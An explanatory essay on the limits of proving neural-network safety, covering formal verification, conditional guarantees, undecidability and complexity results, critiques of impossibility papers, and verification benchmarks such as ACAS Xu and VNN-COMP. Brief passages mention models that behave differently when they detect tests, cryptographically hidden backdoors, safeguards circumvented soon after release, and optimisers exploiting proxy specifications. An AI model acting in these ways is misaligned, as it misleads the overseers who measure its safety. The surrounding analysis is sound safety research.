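# Can Safety Measures for Neural-Network AI Be Proven, and Why Can Tested Safety Margins Shrink?

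## What it means to prove or to test that a learned system is safe

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the system performs well. Developers add safety measures, meaning anything intended to make harm less likely or less severe, such as extra training, filters, monitors, isolation from computer networks, and limits on use. Some claims that these measures work are based on mathematical proof, and others on tests or experience with the system in use.

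Researchers disagree about how far proof can show that a learned system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and that its developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. Critics usually answer that a proof covers a mathematical description, not the world in which harm happens. The two sides often mean different things by "proven".

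### Why nobody can read the rules off a network

A conventional program does what a programmer wrote. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant, and passes the sum on. Many networks include a step called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with examples or a reward signal and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The code that runs the finished network is short and readable, but it contains only instructions for multiplying and adding, and the system's behavior depends on the weights.

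Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs for any pair of real numbers. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it is far from clear what it computes. Bollig lists its outputs for three pairs of inputs, and each is close to the larger input: 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Working through the same weights with −5 and −3, however, gives 0.07 instead of about −3, because all three ReLU units output zero and only the network's constant term remains. The three examples don't show this failure because all their inputs are positive. This network has 13 adjustable numbers, while a modern language model has billions.

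"Returns the larger input" is a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour or outcome that a system must satisfy. For most neural-network tasks, no such statement exists. Bollig's example is a program that labels photographs of animals. To call it correct in the mathematical sense, someone would have to write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that machine learning is effective but "offers no formal guarantees on the correctness of the resulting behaviour". People can, however, write a specification for some narrower property and check the trained network against it. For example, they might require that small changes to a photograph do not change its label, or that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

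The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a partial exception, an automated method that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the algorithm inside it. The researchers then proved, in a verification language called Dafny, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers only the extracted program, so to benefit from it a developer has to run that program in place of the network or prove that the two always agree.

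### Three strengths of claim

A test runs the system on one input and records the result. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every case the model covers. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a required property $\psi$, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verification software usually searches $X$ for a counterexample to the property. If the software proves that none exists, the property holds throughout $X$.

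Consider a delivery robot in an office building that must not enter a stairwell. A large neural network steers it. Between the network and the wheels sits a simple brake rule: when the front sensor measures 0.5 m or less to the edge of the stairs, the brakes come on, whatever the network commands. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the robot starts well clear of the stairs and drives only forwards, at 1 m/s at most. The brakes bite within 0.1 seconds and then slow the robot by at least 2 m/s². The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 m. The stopping distance is then at most

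$$1 \times 0.1 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.35\ \text{m},$$

and when the rule triggers the robot still has at least 0.4 m of floor. It never goes over the edge. This is a proof covering all cases in the model, and it needed no knowledge of the network at all.

Sensor makers rarely promise that the error will never exceed 0.1 m, though. If it does so on at most one approach in 100,000, the same algebra shows only that the robot enters the stairwell on at most one approach in 100,000. This is an upper bound on the failure rate, the chance of a defined failure per unit of use (here, per approach). A bound can also come from data. If the robot made 3,000 independent trial approaches without entering the stairwell, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, provided that the trials resemble the approaches the robot will later make.

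Often the only evidence available is a count of failures in tests. Staff send the robot past the stairs 4,000 times, it falls down them twice, and they estimate the failure rate at one in 2,000. The true rate could be higher or lower. The estimate also doesn't cover the carpeted corridor on the fifth floor, where nobody tested the robot.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes a similar range, which includes worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals. It says that testing gives no formal guarantee but remains crucial for critical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues set a stricter minimum. Where they cannot get a proof or a sound bound, they accept an estimated bound only if the estimate converges with more computation, so a tally of trial runs would not qualify. Still, a stronger form of claim is not always more informative, since the proof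 concerns stairs in a model while the 4,000 trials took place on real stairs.

### Every proof about the world has an "if" in it

The robot proof relied on a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. In this case, the model consists of some school physics and a limit on sensor error. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs ("if the reading is 0.5 m or less, the command is to brake"). Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people usually care about outcomes ("the robot stays out of the stairwell"), and proving those requires a world model. The theorem then applies to the real robot only if the model's assumptions hold. On a wet floor where the brakes manage only 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 0.6 m and the robot goes down the stairs. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is false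 on that floor.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general pattern as a formula:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G).$$

In words, if the model $m$, with its training and calibration data $x$, satisfies the abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$, and the assumptions $A$ hold for the whole configuration $u$ of model, data, machine and surroundings, then the real machine $w$ in its real environment $e$ satisfies the guarantee $G$. A claim of this form is a conditional guarantee, a proven claim that holds only if its stated assumptions are true.

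Safety analyses often fail to state their assumptions. Li and colleagues found 423 assumptions in 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical parts. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned modelling. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, even though a robot with a bad sensor can violate almost any safety property. They conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. One paper in their survey does better by stating a condition that an operator can monitor. Its safety proof assumes that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements go missing.

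Another assumption on their list, which matters a great deal for learned systems, is that there is no distribution shift, meaning no difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Distribution shift undermines estimates from tests as readily as it undermines proofs. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human stepping in probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles under the same operating conditions. That figure may no longer hold once human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, even though the car itself has not changed.

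Even with a very good world model, a safety guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues show that, in a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proven over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and a robot takes ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability drops to about 37% after a million steps, or a little under 28 hours. The real probability may be far higher, since most modelling errors will not make the robot fall down the stairs, but the proof does not establish that.

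In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in effect, that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. This seems correct, but inspecting an assumption helps more when people can also test it. An engineer can pour water on a floor and measure the braking distance, but it is much less obvious how anyone would check that a chatbot's future users will resemble its past ones.

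A claim that a system is "proven safe" is incomplete unless it specifies the property, the boundary of the system and the assumptions. For the robot, the full claim is that the machine (chassis, sensor, brakes and brake rule) does not cross the edge of the stairs under its own power, provided that the limits on speed, direction, delay, braking and sensor error all hold. A cleaner pushing the robot down the stairs would not refute this claim, because it covers only movement under the robot's own power.

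### The network, the safeguard and the outcome

A reported proof of safety may be about the network, the safeguard around it, or what happens in the world. In practice, what is proven about one may not hold for the others, as in the case of a real robot.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's software in two. A large pretrained model processes camera images and language instructions, then passes a short list of numbers to a very small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives distance readings from a laser scanner and chooses the robot's action. Verification covers only the small network, which must behave safely for every list of numbers the large model could send, including those that result from hallucinations. In a simulated indoor task, the procedure certified 78.9% of the small network's possible inputs.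 For the rest, a runtime shield checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones.

They have therefore proven nothing about the large network. For the small one, they have shown with 99.99% confidence that inputs leading to a violation fill at most 0.5% of the certified region. This is a share of the input space, not of the robot's operating time, so a robot that spent most of its time among those inputs would do much worse. Their formula for the violation rate includes a factor that accounts for this.

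In simulation, the observed share of runs with a violation fell from 1.3% to zero once the shield was on. Corsi and colleagues then tested a version of the system, certified at a lower confidence of 97.6%, on a physical robot for 18 runs. It had no collisions with the shield, compared with five in 18 runs (27.8%) without it. The difference is encouraging, but zero collisions in 18 independent runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of around 15%. Corsi and colleagues note that the guarantee also depends on correctly calibrated sensors. The sensors would also need to be able to detect the relevant hazards. A laser scan that looks for obstacles ahead, for example, would presumably register a descending staircase as open floor.

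The same gap exists outside robotics. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but no one had proven anything about the landing itself. By the essay's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it. A commenter on the essay objects that it attacks much broader claims than many proponents make. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens is a far smaller task than proving that whatever it makes is harmless. The objection is fair, and it relies on choosing a property so narrow that a proof about the safeguard is almost enough to establish it.

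### Safety margins, when the beam changes too

An engineer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes might choose one rated for 30. The extra 20 tonnes are a safety margin, meant to cover whatever the calculation left out, such as a flaw in the steel or an unusually heavy truck. More generally, a safeguard's margin is the gap between what it can withstand and what it will meet. For a whole system, the margin is the gap between the risk it poses and the risk that people judge tolerable. Margins and theory together can make structures much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once civil engineers understood bridges better.

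The beam's rating stays useful for decades because steel keeps its properties and traffic isn't aimed at the weakest joint. A new AI model can change both the load on a safety measure and the measure's strength at once. The delivery robot had 0.4 m of floor and needed 0.35 m to stop, a margin of 5 cm. If the next version drives 20% faster, at 1.2 m/s, it needs 0.48 m and falls 8 cm short, even with the same brake rule and the same stairs.

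The other change is harder to spot. The proof assumed that the robot drives only forwards, the way its sensor points. Suppose nothing enforced this, and the old network simply never reversed in thousands of runs. After further training, the new network backs out of lifts because it saves a few seconds. If a lift is opposite the stairs, the robot could reverse towards them without detecting them. A speed limiter in the motor and a block on reverse gear would have kept both assumptions true for any network, which is a good reason to enforce as many assumptions as possible in hardware.

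General-purpose models offer fewer opportunities for that, and their safeguards also have to withstand people and software actively searching for a way through. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. They also warn that when a specification uses a measurable stand-in for harm, the stand-in may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises hard against it. A more capable optimiser therefore requires a more accurate specification. And if a model can detect features that occur only in tests, and behaves differently when they are present, its developers will measure a safety margin that does not exist in use.

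## Theorems on what cannot be proven, and how far they reach

A proof that covered every possible input would also cover behaviour that a model shows only outside tests. Several researchers argue that mathematics rules out such proofs for advanced AI, and some conclude that nobody can make advanced AI fully safe. The classical theorems they start from are sound. The problems with their arguments are mostly in applying a theorem to a particular AI system, and in a few of the newer proofs.

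### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose such a program, $H$, did exist. Someone could then write a program $D$ that reads the code of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own code. If $p$ would stop, $D$ loops forever, and if $p$ would loop forever, $D$ stops. When given its own code, $D$ would then stop if and only if it loops forever. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no program always finishes with the right answer.

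In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how the code is written, and if some programs have it and others lack it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set.

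The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Let $P$ be the property, and suppose that a program that never answers lacks it. (If such a program has $P$, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let $q$ be a program that has $P$. To find out whether a program $T$ stops on input $I$, we can write a new program $W$ that first runs $T$ on $I$, discards the result, and then runs $q$ on $W$'s own input. If $T$ stops, $W$ behaves exactly like $q$ and has $P$. If $T$ runs forever, $W$ never answers and lacks $P$. Applying the checker to $W$ would therefore determine whether $T$ stops.

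The theorem rules out a checker that gives the correct answer for every program. It allows one that sometimes answers "don't know" but is never wrong when it gives a definite answer. Programmers routinely use such tools. For example, the compiler for the Rust language rejects some harmless programs because it cannot verify that they handle memory correctly, and the programmer rewrites them until it can.

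### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021), apply the same construction to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They consider a function Harm(R, D) that would decide whether a program R, given the state of the world D, will harm humans. They then write a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) and afterwards calls a routine, HarmHumans(). The Turing machine runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone by itself, so the whole program harms humans exactly when the Turing machine stops. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem.

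Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, objects that this settles the matter only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues weaken that objection by assuming that their superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its input can contain any program for it to run. Predicting what one fixed machine of this kind will do across all possible inputs is as hard as predicting what all programs will do. For example, someone could give it the program $T$ and tell it to do something harmful as soon as $T$ stops.

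Their definition of containment is easier to dispute. They count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This definition rules out leaving the machine switched off or blocking every request whose outcome the controller cannot work out, though both would prevent the harm. A controller could also disable HarmHumans(), which would make the program in the proof harmless whether or not $T$ stops. A real AI has no single routine of that name, and working out which of its actions hurt people is hard, though that difficulty is different from the halting problem.

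Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction can be with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Among machines with five working states, the record holder in 2016 ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. The general busy-beaver problem is undecidable, which means no single method can solve every case, but people can still solve particular cases. In 2024, an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, used a computer-checked proof to settle the question for every five-state machine and confirmed the old record.

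Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipate the reply that designers could stick to programs simple enough to verify. They think this would defeat the purpose, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to be written in a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. This claim about what makes a machine useful is not a theorem. Using a general-purpose language also doesn't rule out verification, since people can write a sorting routine in one and prove it correct. Still, AI agents that write and run their own code come close to meeting the assumption that the machine can simulate any program. They fall short mainly because their memory is finite.

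### How long a check can take

Undecidability requires unlimited memory or inputs of unlimited size. A network with a fixed size, numerical precision and input length has neither, so the question is decidable in principle. As Melo and colleagues note, if the input is $L$ bits long, a checker can run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and look at each output. But for a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, $L$ is 6,272, which gives about $10^{1888}$ images. That is far too many to ever check, since the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms.

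A property can also be proven without trying every input. One line of algebra shows that Bollig's simpler network returns the larger of any two real numbers. For ReLU networks in general, a checker can use the fact that each unit is either on (it passes its sum along) or off (it outputs zero). Once the checker fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find out whether any input breaks a simple property. But the maximum number of on-off patterns doubles with each added unit, from 8 for three units to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, for 300 units.

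Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input breaks the property, and the evidence is that input. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. "Fast" means that the running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. On the hardest cases, every known method takes exponential time, so adding a few units to the network can double the running time.

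The complementary question, whether the property holds for every input, is in the class coNP. A false claim of safety has a counterexample that is quick to check, but a true claim may have no short proof.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to check because they process text of varying length. Their attention heads determine how much each position in the text counts. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026) studied simplified transformers in which each head selects only the position with the highest score. They proved that deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete.

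EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size $n$. The running time can grow even faster, because a computer with $2^n$ bits of memory can pass through $2^{2^n}$ different states before it repeats one. For $n = 10$ this is already about $10^{308}$, and each increase of $n$ by one squares the number. Mathematicians have proven that no fast method exists for the hardest problems in EXPSPACE, whereas for NP-complete problems this is believed but not proven.

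Real transformers blend information from many positions instead of picking one. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplification as a stepping stone, partly because real transformers often concentrate on very few positions. The problem is no easier for other versions of the model. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a proof that it is NEXP-hard with fixed numerical precision, so even checking the evidence for a "yes" answer may take exponential time. With ordinary soft attention and unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable.

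A deployed model has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so neither undecidability nor the EXPSPACE result applies to it directly. Bergsträßer and colleagues challenge other researchers to try automated verification on transformers despite the worst-case complexity. According to Bollig, researchers have so far addressed transformer verification only "sparingly".

### Proofs aimed at alignment itself

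Some recent papers use these results to argue that nobody can certify alignment, which here means that a system behaves as people intend. The ones by Yao, Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and Großmann are preprints without peer review.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for checking alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time. Agarwal attributes this limit to a semantic barrier, consisting of the theorems of Katz and Rice, and a statistical barrier. Agarwal concedes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem, so only NP-hardness remains as a semantic barrier for them.

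The statistical barrier is Agarwal's claim that no finite set of observations can establish a property over an unlimited range of inputs. The paper illustrates this with a system that has one adjustable number, $\theta$. For any input $x$ between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if $x > \theta$ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. A system with $\theta = 0.04$ is aligned and one with $\theta = 0.06$ is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps between the tested inputs, so there is always an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on every test.

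This is correct as a statement about tests. But someone who opens the file and reads $\theta = 0.04$ needs no tests. The proof assumes that a checker learns about a system only by running it on inputs, although Agarwal's definition hands the checker the system itself. An experiment in the same paper brings out the difference. Agarwal trained a network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs, then applied a method that pushes a whole range of inputs through the layers at once. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square, which is infinitely many inputs, without testing them one by one. It failed on larger boxes because its estimates became too loose. (The network got only 95% of a grid of test points right, so the property may also be false in part of the square.)

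Giving up completeness is also a smaller loss than the trilemma implies, because a developer's procedure doesn't need to recognise every safe system, only the one they want to deploy.

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in *Scientific American* by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, relies on similar reasoning. Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until a certain date and then lie. All data from before that date fit both rules equally well. Every load test ever made is likewise consistent with steel that turns brittle at some future date, but engineers dismiss that possibility because they understand why steel is strong. Arvan's argument has force to the extent that nobody has a comparable understanding of what a large network has learned, so it shows a gap in current knowledge more than a permanent barrier.

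*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility", and the computational one is the most solid. Its proof takes a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs. Deciding whether a formula is true for all inputs is coNP-complete, so verifying perfect safety is at least as hard. The proof still holds if a small failure rate is tolerated, as long as that rate is below $2^{-m}$, the failure rate of a system that fails on exactly one input.

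Yao then claims that for any sufficiently complex system, verification is intractable at a tolerance of one in a billion. The theorem does not cover that tolerance for complex systems, because $2^{-m}$ is already below one in a billion at $m = 30$ and shrinks further as $m$ grows. About three billion independent random inputs without a failure would support a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, at least for inputs like those in the sample.

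Yao's geometric pillar has a more serious fault. It is meant to show that safe networks have measure zero, so that picking weights at random would have no chance of finding one. The proof takes a network that is safe by some margin and, under an assumption about how the margin varies, finds a small change in the weights that reduces it. But the network may still be safe with the smaller margin. Yao treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so every network close enough to one with margin to spare is also safe, and together these networks have more than measure zero. In a simulation in the same paper, about 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%, so random sampling did find safe policies. Yao also argues that training will almost surely miss the safe networks, but assumes their thinness as an axiom.

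*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita grants that anyone can, in principle, exhaustively check one fixed finite system, but uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. That is true, but a developer who runs one system on known hardware does not need a certificate that covers all of them.

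The paper's newer material concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of rewrite, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine in advance whether its next version will be, but this does not follow. In the paper's example, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and the rewrite makes it answer only when the input is 0. Anyone who knows that the present program has the property therefore knows that the next one won't. The difficulty in the theorem comes from not knowing the program's present status.

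Rice's theorem does imply the weaker claim that no checker can correctly judge every possible replacement program. A system could still reject any replacement that lacks a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita treats such proof requirements as a sacrifice, for instance of generality. The paper defines AGI as able to simulate any computation and to modify itself without limit, and a system that stops changing what it computes becomes "narrow AI", however capable it is. To that extent, the conflict between safety and generality follows from these definitions.

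Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects the results of Katz, Bergsträßer, Alfonseca, Agarwal and Yao, and adds that researchers have also proven computational limits on filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Not all of these results are separate evidence, since Agarwal's semantic barrier repeats Katz's result and Rice's theorem. Großmann acknowledges that the verification results describe worst cases and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He concludes that there is little prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment under open-ended use. This conclusion seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

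Yampolskiy's journal article *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that the best people can hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI". Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. This conclusion is easy to accept, since few engineers would claim 100% safety for anything that operates in the physical world. Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety is no safety where humanity's survival is at stake. No theorem establishes this, and it is hard to accept as stated, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, though terrible, is far better than a one-in-ten chance.

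### Two kinds of worst case

Yao answers the objection that these are only worst-case results by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals will look for edge cases and exploit them, so its deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to want a property to hold for every input, but it doesn't show that a given network is hard to verify. NP-completeness is about the hardest networks that a checker might receive, and an attacker who searches for bad inputs to an existing network does not turn it into one of them. For the same reason, verification tools can succeed on some real networks despite the theorem.

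The reply is stronger when somebody builds a network to resist checking. Yao describes a backdoor that depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that detecting the dangerous behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A company could face something like this when it inspects a model that came from an untrusted supplier or was trained by another AI. A developer who wants their own model to be checkable is in a better position, but ordinary training doesn't aim for checkability and isn't guaranteed to produce a model that is easy to check.

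### Systems that people build to be checked

In *Scientific Reports*, Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They advise developers to start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that preserve it, rather than train an arbitrary model and then try to prove that it is aligned. This produces infinitely many systems that have the property by construction, even though no program can identify all the other systems that have it.

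Halting is their main example. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then finishes, so any finite stack of layers also finishes. Other properties are harder to preserve when components are combined. A module that reads private files and a module that sends e-mail may each be harmless alone but can leak the files together. Großmann argues more generally that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned. For each property, the approach therefore needs a new proof that combining components preserves it. Halting alone also prevents little harm, because a program can do damage before it stops.

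They also describe a filter that works for any network that halts. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default answer that the judge accepts. The combined system's output therefore passes the check on every input, and as with the delivery robot's brake rule, nobody has to understand the network. The filter requires extra computation, and some of the default answers are useless.

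Everything then depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that writing it is the main practical difficulty. One line of code can ensure that a confidence score lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a function that recognises advice that will harm whoever follows it.

Rice's theorem also applies when the output is itself a program, as it often is with a coding assistant. Approving all harmless programs and no others is an undecidable problem for a judge, however small the network that wrote them. Developers can avoid this problem by having the judge approve only programs that come with a proof of safety, or by running programs under strict limits on time, memory and access. Either approach will block some harmless programs, much as the Rust compiler rejects some memory-safe ones.

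## What has been proven about real neural networks

Researchers have proven thousands of properties of particular networks, even though verification is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks a checker might receive. Most of the proofs come from software that combines quick estimates with splitting into cases. A network small enough to check by hand can show how this works.

### A proof by hand

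Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, that computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The claim to prove is that $y \le 1$ for all inputs. Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second unit has the same range, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it includes the case where both units output 1 at once. That case is impossible, since each input would have to be larger than the other.

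Splitting the inputs into two cases, by which one is larger, solves the problem. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 1$. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first unit outputs zero and $y = x_2 - x_1 \le 1$. These cases cover every input, so the claim always holds.

The loose bound of 2 was still sound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general condition for soundness, which is that the estimated set of outputs must contain every output the network can produce. If the whole estimated set satisfies a property, so does the network. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, since a bound of 2 does not mean that $y$ ever exceeds 1.

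Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. For $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$, which joins its values at the two ends. Using this line for both units gives

$$y \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve how each term depends on them. The best current tools rely on linear bounds of this kind, but such bounds don't always suffice. For example, they can't prove that $y \le x_1 + x_2$, which is also true. When both inputs are 0, the property requires $y \le 0$, but the linear bound still allows $y = 1$. Splitting into the same two cases proves the property immediately.

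Suppose a network contains $n$ such pairs of units, each with its own two inputs. Each pair can be in either of its two cases regardless of the others, so there are $2^n$ combinations. Later layers mix the pairs' outputs, so a checker can't in general analyze the pairs one at a time.

Verification tools avoid checking most of these cases individually by using a method called branch and bound. The tool first computes a quick bound for the whole input region and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise, it picks one unit that could be either on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes a new bound for each. It keeps splitting only where the bound is still too weak. In a network with 300 units, a bound that settles a branch after ten splits covers up to $2^{290}$ patterns at once. Units whose input cannot change sign within the region never need a split.

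A tool can also split the inputs rather than the units. If we cut the square of possible inputs above into quarters, plain interval bounds prove $y \le 1$ in each. This works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of each of 3,000 inputs would produce $2^{3000}$ pieces.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The field's standard example comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which proved properties of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Each network receives five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict" and various turns. Earlier tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with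 a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with trial values for all the variables and repairs the violated constraints one at a time. Katz and colleagues represented each ReLU unit by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU step. These values may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU function, and the program repairs them along with the other violated constraints. It splits a unit into its two cases only occasionally. In their experiments, many units were irrelevant to the property being checked, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

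Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. These specifications cover large regions of inputs, each with a clear meaning in aviation. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small disturbances do not change the advice.

The ACAS Xu problems have since become a routine test. There are 186 of them, because researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the fastest runs took a second or two. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, so these prototype networks fail about a quarter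 of the checks.

None of these proofs shows that two aircraft stay apart. They concern the advice, and what happens next depends on how the aircraft responds.

### The 2026 verification competition

The current figures come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that started in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams took part, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

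The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The overall rate slightly overstates performance, because nearly a third of the problems concern two tiny networks that classify sentences. The table shows how much the results vary between sets of problems.

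| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
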